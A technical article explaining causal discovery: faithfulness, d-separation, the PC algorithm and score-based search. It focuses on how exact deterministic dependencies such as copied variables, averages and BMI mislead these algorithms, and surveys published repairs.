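# Deterministic dependencies, causal discovery and the modelling of agents

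## Causal graphs, faithfulness and how causal structure is inferred from data

Causal discovery tries to work out which variables cause which from data, usually data that did not come from an experiment. A hospital can find out whether a drug lowers blood pressure by giving it to some patients and withholding it from others. Often such an experiment would cost too much or be unethical, and researchers have only a table of measurements. Since the 1990s, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have written algorithms that take such a table and return a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Geneticists, ecologists, epidemiologists and neuroscientists use these algorithms.

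Many causal discovery algorithms look for statistical independences between variables and use them to infer the arrows of the causal graph. This inference assumes faithfulness, which means roughly that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from coincidence. Faithfulness fails when one variable is an exact function of others, without noise. Exact functions occur in machinery, in accounts and in anything computed by a formula. They also occur in agents, whose decisions may follow exactly from their program and observations.

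### Independence, graphs and equations

Two variables X and Z are independent, in symbols X ⊥ Z, if learning one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given Y, in symbols X ⊥ Z | Y, if the same holds for someone who already knows Y:

P(x, z | y) = P(x | y) · P(z | y) for all values x, y and z.

Forré and Mooij (2025), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Causality*, plot Nobel prizes per head against chocolate consumption per head across countries and find a correlation of 0.69. One possible explanation is that wealth increases both. If this fully explained the correlation, chocolate consumption and prizes would be independent given wealth, meaning that among equally rich countries, chocolate consumption would not help predict prizes.

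In a causal graph, each variable is a node, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. According to Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, X → Y means that if every other variable in the graph stays fixed, X and Y will vary together when someone forces X to vary, but not when someone forces Y to vary. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables the graph includes. Adding a variable between X and Y may replace the single arrow with two.

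A structural causal model supplies the machinery behind the arrows. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, define it as one equation per variable,

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ (its "parents" in the graph) and Uᵢ for a noise term that covers everything else. The usual further assumption is that the noise terms are independent of one another, which rules out an unmeasured variable influencing two of the measured ones. The sign := gives the equation a direction. One could often solve it backwards for a parent, and the arithmetic would be right, but the result would not describe how the parent comes about. All the randomness sits in the noise terms.

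Here is a small model to keep in hand. A bit X is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Y copies X but flips it with probability 0.1, and Z copies Y with the same error rate, like a message that crosses a bad line twice:

X := U₁, Y := |X − U₂|, Z := |Y − U₃|.

The graph is X → Y → Z. Y equals X when U₂ is 0 and is the opposite bit when U₂ is 1, which happens a tenth of the time. Z depends on Y and U₃ in the same way.

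### Chains, forks, colliders and d-separation

The noisy line is a chain. X and Z are dependent, but once Y is known, X provides no further information about Z. The same is true of a fork, X ← Y → Z, where the common cause Y makes X and Z dependent and conditioning on Y removes the dependence.

In a collider, X → Y ← Z, by contrast, X and Z are independent until one conditions on their common effect, Y. Suppose a car fails to start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty. The two faults may be unrelated across all cars, but among cars that will not start, a good battery makes an empty tank nearly certain. Conditioning on a later effect of Y, such as the driver's call to a garage, also creates dependence, though normally a weaker one.

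The d-separation rule extends these patterns to graphs of any size. A path is a route along edges, whichever way the arrows point. A set S of variables blocks a path if either of these is true:

- the path has a non-collider that belongs to S;
- the path has a collider, and neither that collider nor any of its descendants belongs to S.

If S blocks every path between X and Z, then S d-separates X from Z. This can be checked from the graph without knowing any probabilities.

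### The Markov condition and its converse

Two converse conditions connect the graph to the data. The Markov condition is that whenever S d-separates X from Z in the graph, X ⊥ Z | S holds in the distribution. Equivalently, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its direct causes. For the noisy line, the joint probability therefore factorises as P(x) · P(y | x) · P(z | y). A structural causal model with independent noise implies the Markov condition, as *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) points out.

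Faithfulness is the converse: whenever X ⊥ Z | S holds in the distribution, S d-separates X from Z in the graph. Nothing guarantees it. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the textbook violation, in which two effects cancel. With simple coefficients it reads

X₁ := U₁, X₂ := X₁ + U₂, X₃ := −X₁ + X₂ + U₃,

where the noise terms are independent standard normal variables. Substituting the second equation into the third gives X₃ = U₂ + U₃, and X₁ has dropped out. It pushes X₃ down directly and up by the same amount through X₂. The data show X₁ ⊥ X₃ although an arrow joins them.

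A graph is a perfect map of a distribution if it implies exactly the independences that hold in the distribution. When the Markov condition and faithfulness both hold, the true causal graph is a perfect map. But a perfect map need not be the true causal graph. In the cancelling example, the only independence is X₁ ⊥ X₃. The collider X₁ → X₂ ← X₃ implies only this independence, so it is a perfect map, yet it leaves out one real arrow and reverses another. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) makes the general point that a graph that matches the independences is a compact representation of them and need not reflect the causal structure.

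Even if faithfulness holds, several graphs may fit the data. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences. This happens exactly when they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same v-structures, which are colliders whose two parents have no edge between them. The chain X → Y → Z, the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z all imply X ⊥ Z | Y and no other independence, so they form one equivalence class, while the collider X → Y ← Z is the only graph in its class.

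### The PC algorithm on a noisy line

The standard method for going from independences to a graph is the PC algorithm. The initials are those of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who invented it, according to *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016). It relies on a consequence of the two conditions: an edge joins two variables exactly when no set of other variables makes them independent. Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, set out the procedure in detail. In outline:

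1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
2. Test each pair for independence, first with no conditioning, then given one neighbouring variable, then given two, and so on. When a test finds independence, delete the edge and store the set that produced it.
3. Look at each triple A − B − C in which A and C have no edge between them. If B is absent from the stored set for A and C, make it a collider, A → B ← C.
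4. Orient further edges wherever the opposite direction would create a new v-structure or a cycle.

On the noisy line, with the exact probabilities in hand, the algorithm runs six tests.

| Pair | Given | Probabilities to compare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | nothing | P(Y=1) is 0.9 if X=1, 0.1 if X=0 | dependent |
| Y, Z | nothing | P(Z=1) is 0.9 if Y=1, 0.1 if Y=0 | dependent |
| X, Z | nothing | P(Z=1) is 0.82 if X=1, 0.18 if X=0 | dependent |
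| X, Y | Z=1 | P(Y=1) is 0.988 if X=1, 0.5 if X=0 | dependent |
| Y, Z | X=1 | P(Z=1) is 0.9 if Y=1, 0.1 if Y=0 | dependent |
| X, Z | Y=1 | P(Z=1) is 0.9 if X=1, 0.9 if X=0 | independent |

(The figure 0.82 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, since Z matches X if neither link flips or both do. Conditioning on the value 0 instead of 1 gives the same verdicts by symmetry.)

The last test deletes the edge between X and Z and stores the set {Y}, leaving X − Y − Z. Because Y is in the stored set, it is not a collider, and step 3 draws no arrows. Step 4 can only orient edges by using existing arrows, so it adds none either. The output is the undirected graph X − Y − Z, which places Y between X and Z but leaves the direction of influence unknown. More data would not help, because the joint distribution is the same if Z is a fair bit, Y is a copy of Z flipped with probability 0.1, and X is a copy of Y flipped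 with probability 0.1.

The algorithm uses colliders to orient edges. Glymour and colleagues give an example with four variables, here labelled A, B, C and D, in which it orients every edge from observational data alone. The true graph is A → C ← B and C → D. A and B are unconditionally independent, so the algorithm removes the edge between them and stores an empty separating set. A and D are independent given C, as are B and D, so it removes those edges too. Because C is not in the set that separates A from B, the algorithm orients A → C ← B. The edge between C and D must then point to D, because the other direction would create another collider at C.

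With real data, the algorithm has to estimate each independence from a sample, and one wrong answer affects which tests it runs later. Colombo and Maathuis ran it on the expression levels of 5,361 yeast genes in 63 organisms, shuffling the order of the genes 25 times. Each run found about 5,000 edges, but about 2,000 of those appeared in half the orderings or fewer. In the worst case, the number of tests also grows exponentially with the number of neighbours a variable has. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) gives an algorithm that often needs far fewer tests, and proves that no method of this type can avoid exponential growth altogether.

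Steps 2 and 3 rely on different parts of faithfulness, which *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang, 2012) separates. Adjacency-faithfulness requires that variables with an edge between them stay dependent whatever one conditions on, and it justifies the deletions in step 2. Orientation-faithfulness justifies the colliders in step 3, and it can fail even when adjacency-faithfulness holds. Suppose B consists of two unrelated bits, A influences only the first, and only the second influences C. The true graph is A → B → C, but A and C are independent whether or not one conditions on B, so the PC algorithm wrongly reports A → B ← C. Ramsey and colleagues' more cautious version of the algorithm finds separating sets both with and without B, and so leaves the triple undecided. But this check assumes adjacency-faithfulness, which exact dependencies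 violate.

### Searching by score

Another family of methods scores each candidate graph on how well it explains the data and searches for the graph with the best score. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, the log-likelihood of the data minus (k/2) · log m, where k is the number of free parameters in the graph and m is the number of data points. With 1,000 rows from the noisy line in exactly the expected proportions, a graph with all three edges scores 6.9 points lower than the chain, because it fits no better and has 7 parameters instead of 5. The collider X → Y ← Z cannot represent the dependence between X and Z, so its log-likelihood is about 222 points lower than the chain's. The chain, the reversed chain and the fork all get the same score, as Markov-equivalent graphs do under this criterion.

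Exact search guarantees the best-scoring graph but soon becomes impractical. There are 29,281 possible graphs for five variables and more than 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen). Greedy equivalence search instead moves from one equivalence class to a neighbouring one, adding edges while the score improves and then removing them. A suitable greedy search provably reaches an optimal score with unlimited data (*Embracing Discrete Search*, 2025), but it can get stuck when data is limited. In one of that paper's comparisons, 20 restarts raised the share of exactly recovered equivalence classes from 40% to 60%. Score-based search still needs an assumption like faithfulness. In the cancelling example, the false collider graph represents the distribution perfectly with one edge fewer than the true graph, so it scores better.

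### What interventions add

An intervention sets a variable, or changes how its value is determined, from outside the system. In a structural causal model, this means replacing the variable's equation. Replacing Y's equation with a constant, Y := 1, is written do(Y = 1), and it removes every arrow into Y from the graph but keeps the arrows out of Y. A randomised trial intervenes by assigning the treatment with a coin toss, so the factors that would otherwise have decided the treatment no longer affect it.

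On the noisy line, someone who merely observes Y = 1 should expect X = 1 and Z = 1 with probability 0.9 each, whichever of the three equivalent graphs is true. Someone who sets Y to 1 gets a different answer for each:

| True graph | P(X=1) after do(Y=1) | P(Z=1) after do(Y=1) |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| X ← Y ← Z | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| X ← Y → Z | 0.9 | 0.9 |

One experiment on the middle variable settles what no amount of passive data could.

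Forré and Mooij illustrate the same difference between observing and intervening with a thermometer whose needle points up exactly when the sun is up. Someone who sees the needle pointing up can be certain that the sun is up, but pushing the needle up leaves the probability that the sun is up at 0.5.

### Exact dependencies, and the trouble with agents

The needle and the sun are also an example of a deterministic dependency, in which one variable is an exact function of others, Y = f(W), where W may be one variable or several. In a structural causal model, this means that the noise term in Y's equation has no effect. Setting the flip probability on the noisy line to zero would produce two such dependencies. Faithfulness then fails because fixing W makes Y a constant, and a constant is independent of everything, including Y's own effects. This is enough to make the PC algorithm delete true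 edges.

The standard defence of faithfulness is that if the probabilities for a fixed graph are drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of an unfaithful result is zero. Meek (2013), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, which dates from 1995, proved this for variables with finitely many values. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines had already proved it for linear Gaussian models. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, drop the restriction to particular families of distributions and show that the faithful distributions for a given graph form an open and dense set. This means that a faithful distribution stays faithful under any small enough change, and that any unfaithful distribution can be made faithful by some arbitrarily small change.

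That is a fair reason not to expect two unrelated effects to cancel exactly, but a much weaker one where exactness is part of the design. An engineer drives the error rate of a copying circuit as close to zero as the budget allows, so the rate is not drawn from a smooth distribution. Boeken and colleagues include exact relations among their examples of unfaithful networks, and Kugler and colleagues note that mechanistic relationships naturally violate faithfulness and that the assumption is untestable.

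Near violations of faithfulness also matter, as Meek suspected. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) says relations between neighbouring points on a climate grid are likely to be nearly deterministic. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) measured how often random systems come close to violating faithfulness even when every variable has noise. A distribution passed their test if each dependence implied by the graph produced a correlation above a chosen threshold. For sparse graphs with six variables, about half the distributions passed at a threshold of 0.03 and about a fifth at 0.1. Separately, they used neural networks to score every possible graph on five variables, and with 8,000 samples recovered the right equivalence class for 35 of 90 datasets.

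Agents can introduce deterministic dependencies into data. For example, a simple program might take an umbrella exactly when the forecast is for rain. In a log of its days, the forecast and the decision are identical columns of bits, and the program leaves no trace in the statistics because it never changes. Yet falsifying the forecast, overriding the decision and rewriting the program are different interventions with different consequences. *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models* (2024) treats an easier problem, finding which inputs directly cause a predictive model's output. One of its guarantees assumes that the output stays dependent on each direct cause whatever else one conditions on. This assumption is weaker than faithfulness, but it still fails if the umbrella program also uses a second forecast that always agrees with the first.

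So the faithfulness assumption behind causal discovery is in doubt where people most want to apply it to agents. It is unclear whether better algorithms, experiments or a different kind of model can distinguish an agent's decision from the computation that produces it and the facts it responds to. Factored sets, which build variables out of independent parts, are one such model.

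## A variable copied along a chain: how an exact dependency misleads the PC algorithm

Repairing the first link of the noisy line, so that Y always equals X, gives about the simplest exact dependency there is:

X := U₁, Y := X, Z := |Y − U₃|.

X is a fair bit, and Z still differs from Y with probability 0.1. The true graph is still X → Y → Z. Although there is one fewer source of noise, the PC algorithm does worse than before and leaves Z unconnected to either X or Y.

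### The six tests again

| Pair | Given | What the probabilities show | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | nothing | Y always equals X | dependent |
| Y, Z | nothing | P(Z=1) is 0.9 if Y=1, 0.1 if Y=0 | dependent |
| X, Z | nothing | P(Z=1) is 0.9 if X=1, 0.1 if X=0 | dependent |
| X, Y | Z | Y always equals X | dependent |
| Y, Z | X | Y has only one possible value | independent |
| X, Z | Y | X has only one possible value | independent |

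The last result agrees with the true graph, where Y d-separates X from Z. The fifth is an artefact, because Y is constant given X, and a constant is independent of everything. The PC algorithm therefore deletes Y − Z as well as X − Z. The order of these two tests does not matter, because X and Y stay neighbours, so the algorithm can still condition on either one when it tests the other's edge to Z. It outputs an edge between X and Y and leaves Z unconnected.

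The independences Y ⊥ Z | X and X ⊥ Z | Y both hold in this chain for any function Y = f(X), not only when X is a bit and Y copies it. *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses the chain in this general form.

This output contradicts the algorithm's own first tests. If Z has no edges, it should be independent of X and of Y, but in the second and third rows of the table Z agrees with each of them nine times in ten. Checking the finished graph against the data would reveal the contradiction, but the PC algorithm doesn't detect it because it never revisits a deletion.

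A failure of faithfulness leaves no such trace when two effects cancel exactly, as in the earlier example. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) discusses a case in which the contraceptive pill raises the risk of thrombosis directly and lowers it by preventing pregnancy. If these effects cancel exactly, no independence test would rule out the absurd graph in which the pill and thrombosis are separate causes of pregnancy.

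Guarding against false edges would not help with the copied chain either. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) modifies the PC algorithm to limit its rate of false discoveries, measured by the dependences a graph wrongly implies. The guarantee is for linear models in which every variable has some noise. By this measure, though, the graph with Z on its own has no errors, because it leaves out dependences but implies no false ones.

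### Why no causal graph is a perfect map

No graph matches all the independences, so a better search would not have found one. The proof uses the intersection axiom, a property of d-separation. In the form needed here, the axiom is that if Y d-separates X from Z, and X d-separates Y from Z, then Z is d-separated from both X and Y without any conditioning.

Suppose the conclusion were false. When we condition on nothing, only colliders block paths, so some path without colliders would join Z to X or Y. Starting from Z, this path meets either X or Y first. If it meets X first, the part from Z to X avoids Y and has no collider. Conditioning on Y therefore leaves that part open, so Y does not d-separate X from Z after all. If it meets Y first, the same reasoning shows that X does not d-separate Y from Z.

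So any causal graph that implies both X ⊥ Z | Y and Y ⊥ Z | X also implies that Z is independent of X and Y. In the copied chain, both conditional independences hold, but Z is not independent of X and Y. Adding hidden variables to the graph would not change this, since the argument works whatever else lies on the path.

Probability distributions obey the intersection axiom only under a condition. Verma and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Networks*, a paper that dates from 1988, list four properties that independence always has, and add intersection as a fifth for distributions that give every combination of values a positive probability. It is easy to see where this matters. Together the two conditional independences yield

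P(z | x) = P(z | x, y) = P(z | y)

for every pair of values x and y that can occur together. If all pairs can occur, P(z | x) for any one x equals P(z | y) for every y, so all these probabilities are the same and Z depends on neither variable. If Y copies X, only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. The equations then tie X = 1 to Y = 1 and X = 0 to Y = 0, but nothing ties the ones to the zeros, and P(Z=1) is free to be 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other.

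### An average and the numbers behind it

*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) applies the same argument to averages. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be several quantities, Y their mean, and Z := Y + N, where N is independent noise. Once the mean is known, the individual values don't help further in predicting Z, and the mean doesn't help once the individual values are known. Yet Z depends on all of them. The proof above still works if X stands for the whole set of quantities, so again no causal graph is a perfect map. Such cases are common in tables that contain both details and a summary of them. One of the paper's examples is the temperature of a gas, which is a function of the energies of its particles.

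With two fair bits X₁ and X₂, the PC algorithm gets part of the graph right. It finds the bits independent of each other, separates each from Z by conditioning on Y, and finally separates Y from Z by conditioning on both bits. It outputs X₁ → Y ← X₂, with both arrows correct, but again leaves Z unconnected. Conditioning on only one bit doesn't separate Y from Z, because the average still varies with the other bit.

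### Copies and summaries

How much we can still learn from the data depends on whether f loses information. If f is one-to-one, Y is just X relabelled, like a temperature converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit, so any independence that holds for X also holds for Y. We then cannot tell from any amount of data whether Z responds to X or to Y. Boeken and colleagues give an example in which D influences A and C, and B is an exact copy of D. Conditioning on B makes A and C independent, although B influences neither. About the best one can do is treat the original and the copy as one variable and study how it relates to the rest.

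If f loses information, we can infer more about the causal structure from the data. Let X be the roll of a die and let Y record whether the number is even. Suppose Z is a noisy bit whose probabilities depend directly on Y, on whether X is above three, or on both.

| Z responds to | X and Z given Y | Y and Z given X | PC output | True edge missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y only | independent | independent | X − Y, with Z alone | Y − Z |
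| X only | dependent | independent | Y − X − Z | none |
| both | dependent | independent | Y − X − Z | Y − Z |

When Z responds only to X, the PC algorithm gives the right answer, because Y has no effects for it to miss. This case is faithful if we count only independences between distinct variables, so Li and colleagues' claim that deterministic relations always violate faithfulness is slightly too strong. The claim is true under the convention of Boeken and colleagues, who also count a variable's independence from itself, because Y is constant given X and therefore independent of itself.

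When Z responds to both X and Y, the algorithm misses the real edge between Y and Z, yet its output is consistent with the data. The only independence in the data is Y ⊥ Z | X, which is exactly what the graph Y − X − Z implies. The data can therefore show whether Y contains everything about X that matters for Z, but not whether Z gets that information through Y or directly from X.

### Nearly exact copies

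Real copying devices make occasional mistakes. Suppose Y differs from X with probability ε, and the second link is unchanged. At either value of X, P(Z=1) is still 0.9 if Y = 1 and 0.1 if Y = 0, so the influence of Y on Z does not weaken as ε falls. But only rows in which X and Y differ can show which of the two Z follows, and those rows become rarer.

| ε | Correlation of Y and Z given X | Bits that Y adds about Z given X | Rows needed to detect the dependence |
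|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.211 | about 43 |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.025 | about 370 |
| 0 | none, since Y is constant | 0 | no number is enough |

(The row counts are for a likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level that should succeed nine times in ten, by the usual large-sample approximation. The approximation is optimistic for ε = 0.01, where 370 rows contain fewer than four mistakes on average.)

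For small ε, the information shrinks in proportion to ε and the number of rows needed grows in inverse proportion, so about 3,600 rows are needed when ε = 0.001. With ε = 0.01 and 100 rows, there is a 37% chance that the data contain no mistakes, in which case nothing in them distinguishes the device from a perfect one. The unconditional correlation between Y and Z is 0.8 throughout. Because the PC algorithm treats a failure to detect dependence as independence, it can delete this strong link when the data lack three or four informative rows.

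### The measure-zero objection

One might object, with the standard defence of faithfulness, that exact dependencies have probability zero. In the copied chain this is easy to make precise. For a given value x, write p for P(Y=1 | x), and d for P(Z=1 | Y=1) − P(Z=1 | Y=0). The covariance of Y and Z given x is

p · (1 − p) · d,

which is zero only if p is exactly 0 or 1, or d is exactly 0. If p and d come from a continuous distribution, this has probability zero. Meek's general proof works the same way. Each independence that the graph does not imply requires the parameters to solve a polynomial equation, one that some parameter values fail, and the solutions of such an equation have no volume.

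As with the copying circuit, the weak point is the assumption of a continuous distribution. The mean of n numbers, by definition, weights each by exactly 1/n. If someone thinks there is even a 5% chance that a column of data was computed from other columns, the theorem does not apply to their beliefs.

Analysts also add exact dependencies themselves. Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, consider pooling records of river runoff from many catchments. They add a variable that labels the catchment to account for unmeasured differences between catchments. Altitude, which they may have measured, is constant within a catchment, so it is an exact function of the label. Conditioning on the label would make altitude independent of runoff even if altitude strongly affects runoff. Their algorithm therefore looks for the effects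 of altitude before it brings in the label.

Even where parameters do vary continuously, "probability zero" is less reassuring than it sounds, because near misses are common. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, studied linear models in which every noise term has variance one and every coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. They asked how often at least one dependence implied by the graph has a correlation, or partial correlation, no larger than some small λ. For a tree with p variables, the share is at least

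1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1),

since each of the p − 1 coefficients has probability λ of being that small. With λ = 0.01, this is 8.6% for ten variables and 63% for a hundred. If the edges form a single loop, ignoring their direction, the bound for ten variables is already 37%. A threshold of 0.01 is not especially fussy: the λ that matters for the PC algorithm is of the order of 1/√n for n rows, so 0.01 goes with something like 10,000 rows.

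The noise in these models has a fixed size, so no variable comes close to being an exact function of its causes. The near misses all come from weak or nearly cancelling effects, and nearly exact copies would add more.

Boeken and colleagues' result that faithful distributions are open and dense does not solve this problem. To find a faithful network near an unfaithful one, they mix a little of a faithful network's mechanisms into each variable's own. For the copied chain, this means adding a small flip probability. A chain with ε = 0.000001 is faithful, but the PC algorithm would need millions of rows to benefit. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that faithful distributions can contain dependences too weak to test for. They also warn that different mathematical meanings of "typical" can conflict. For example, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 can be so full of gaps that it counts as topologically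 negligible, yet have total length one half. Their theorem on the PC algorithm assumes a fixed bound on the conditional densities, which excludes exact functions when the variables are continuous.

### D-separation

Someone who already knows which variables are exact functions of their direct causes can read more independences from a graph than d-separation gives. Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl published a rule for this in 1990, called D-separation with a capital D. A set S fixes a node if the node belongs to S, or if the node is an exact function of its direct causes and S fixes all of them. D-separation keeps the rules of d-separation but also lets S block a path at any non-collider that S fixes, even if that node is not in S. In the copied chain, X fixes Y, so X blocks the path Y → Z.

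Published accounts disagree about whether the rule covers the average. Garrabrant and colleagues write that D-separation "does not cover this case", while Li and colleagues treat such cases as covered. Li and colleagues adopt a weaker version of faithfulness, which they credit to Clark Glymour and equate with the completeness of D-separation. It allows any independence in which the conditioning set determines one of the two variables. The dispute is over whether an endpoint can block a path. The path from Y to Z has no nodes between its ends, so if only intermediate nodes could block a path, this one would stay open and Garrabrant and colleagues would be right.

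The original wording favours Li and colleagues. Verma and Pearl call the rule by an earlier name, ID-separation, and credit it to technical report R-116. The reference list of *d-Separation* (2013), another paper from that period, gives the draft of the 1990 article as R-116-I. According to Verma and Pearl, a path is also inactive if there is "a node on the path which is determined by" the conditioning set. Y is on the path from Y to Z, and the individual values determine it. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026), whose definition of D-separation draws on the 1990 article, explicitly allows the blocking node to be an endpoint.

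*A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013) gives a test for D-separation that reaches the same answer without any convention about endpoints. For each node outside the conditioning set that is an exact function of its direct causes, the test replaces the arrows out of that node with arrows from those causes, then checks for ordinary separation. For the average, Y → Z becomes arrows from X₁, …, Xₙ to Z, and the individual values then separate Y from Z, so D-separation covers this case. The impossibility proof does not apply to D-separation, because D-separation violates the intersection axiom, as the distribution does.

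D-separation does have a gap, which the example with A, B, C and D shows. B is an exact copy of D, so conditioning on B fixes the value of D and makes A and C independent. But D-separation treats only effects as determined by their causes, not the reverse, so it does not count D as fixed given B and leaves the path A ← D → C open. Boeken and colleagues accordingly describe D-separation as taking account of only part of the determinism. Garrabrant and colleagues' general complaint therefore still holds, though the example supporting it differs from theirs.

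The PC algorithm also cannot use D-separation directly, because D-separation starts from a known graph with the exact functions marked. An algorithm given only data would first have to identify those functions from it.

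## Body mass index and drug clearance: algorithms that look for exact dependencies first

Many tables contain columns computed from other columns. A clinic measures height and weight and adds the body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A drug trial may report how fast the body clears a drug (the clearance), the volume through which the drug appears to spread, and an elimination rate, which is the clearance divided by the volume.

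Any two of height, weight and BMI determine the third. If a disease depends on BMI, conditioning on height and weight makes BMI a constant, so the PC algorithm deletes the edge between BMI and the disease. Li and colleagues note that the algorithm can be expected to delete every other edge from these three variables to the rest of the graph too. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to correct this by finding such exact dependencies first and handling them separately.

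### Skipping the misleading tests

The 1996 manual for TETRAD 3, a causal discovery program by Peter Spirtes, Richard Scheines and colleagues, suggested removing every variable that is an exact function of others before the search begins. *An Efficient Bayesian Network Structure Learning Algorithm* (Mabrouk, Gonzales and colleagues, 2014), written as part of an effort to reconstruct nuclear accidents from sensor readings, gives two reasons for keeping such variables. If Y and Z cause X, and X causes T, a graph without X cannot show that Y and Z affect T only through X. Removing a variable can also make tests much harder. Suppose X is the parity of five bits, and W depends on X and two further bits. A test of W against X and the two further bits sorts the rows of data into 16 cells. Without X, the test must use the five bits instead, which spreads the same rows over 256 cells.

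BMI illustrates another difficulty. Weight is also an exact function of BMI and height, so the data do not show which column to drop.

Luo (2006), in *Learning Bayesian Networks in Semi-deterministic Systems*, keeps every variable but changes which tests count. Under Luo's rule, an independence cannot delete an edge if the conditioning set fixes either end of it. This works well for the average of two bits but badly for the copied chain:

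| Search | Copied chain, X → Y → Z | Average, X₁ → Y ← X₂ with Y → Z |
|---|---|---|
| PC | X − Y, with Z alone | X₁ → Y ← X₂, with Z alone |
| PC after dropping Y | X − Z | X₁ → Z ← X₂ |
| Luo's rule | all three edges | the true graph |
| Mabrouk and colleagues' rules | one copy dropped, the other joined to Z | the true graph |

When Y is the average of two bits, the rule ignores the independence of Y and Z given both bits, because the bits determine Y. It still uses the independence of each bit from Z given Y, because an average of one half does not determine either bit. In the copied chain, X and Y determine each other, so the rule ignores both conditional independences and keeps every edge. The resulting graph implies no independences, so it is compatible with any data on three variables.

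Luo gives a sufficient condition for the method to recover the network. Mabrouk and colleagues describe a case in which the method fails. In this case, X causes Y and Z, which together determine T. Only conditioning on both Y and Z separates X from T, but because Y and Z determine T, the method keeps a false edge between X and T.

In 2007, Clark Glymour proposed a related procedure that leaves suspected deterministic variables out of the conditioning sets. The current Tetrad software includes a version of it, called *PCD*. According to its manual page, PCD looks for exact and nearly exact relations, skips the tests that those relations would make unreliable, and otherwise proceeds like PC. It can miss subtle relations, and it does not allow for hidden common causes.

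The manual page warns of false edges, whereas Li and colleagues and Mabrouk and colleagues stress missing ones. A missing edge can lead to a false one. PC conditions only on current neighbours, so if it wrongly deletes the edge between A and B, it may never condition on B when it tests A against C, and a false edge between A and C can survive. Rodrigues de Morais, Aussem and Corbex (2008), in *Handling almost-deterministic relationships in constraint-based Bayesian network discovery*, describe such chains of errors in data with nearly exact relations. Their repair keeps an edge if the search from either end finds it, instead of requiring both searches to find it. Mabrouk and colleagues show that this restores missing edges but also adds false ones.

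In 2012, Jan Lemeire and colleagues described a broader class of failures, which they called information equivalence. X and Y are information equivalent with respect to Z if each depends on Z but becomes independent of Z once the other is known. (The full definition allows sets of variables and further conditioning.) The copied chain fits this description, but so do some variables that are not functions of each other. Suppose X and Y are two dice that always land both even or both odd but are otherwise unrelated, and Z is a noisy signal of whether they are even. Both dice carry the same information about Z, but neither determines the other's value. When Lemeire's algorithm detects such an equivalence, it keeps the edge. Mabrouk and colleagues found that the independence tests often failed to detect real equivalences.

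Their own method detects exact functions by conditional entropy, a measure of the uncertainty left in X once W is known, which is zero exactly when W fixes X. It skips the same tests as Luo's but adds rules that remove and orient edges. For a variable X = f(W):

- delete the edge between X and Y if Y is not part of W but already has edges to everything in W;
- delete the edge between X and another exact function if neither is an input of the other;
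- point arrows from W into X, and from X to its remaining neighbours.

The rule about existing neighbours removes the false edge between X and T in the example above. The method was tested on 750 simulated datasets with 10 to 50 variables, of which 1 to 15 were exact functions. The share of true edges it recovered was about 25% higher than for Luo's method and 15% higher than for the method of Rodrigues de Morais and colleagues.

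These rules preserve the distribution, which is a weaker aim than recovering the causes. If a disease responds to BMI and separately to height and weight, the method deletes the arrow from BMI because the graph fits just as well without it. The orientation rule also treats whatever determines a variable as its cause, which is wrong if the algorithm finds that BMI and height determine weight. If two variables are one-to-one functions of each other, the method discards one. Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* that most of these early repairs come without an account of which graphs they can identify.

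### The sparsest graph that fits

All these repairs modify a procedure that deletes edges one test at a time. Score-based methods evaluate the whole graph, so a graph in which Z depends on nothing gets a worse score. With 1,000 rows of the copied chain in the expected proportions, a graph with no edges to Z has a penalty 3.5 points smaller under the Bayesian information criterion, but its log-likelihood is 368 points lower.

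Li and colleagues therefore propose exact search, which also requires an assumption, called the sparsest Markov representation assumption. *Differentiable Structure Learning and Causal Discovery for General Binary Data* (2025) defines it formally. The true graph must satisfy the Markov condition, and any other graph that satisfies the condition but is not Markov equivalent to the true graph must have more edges than the true graph.

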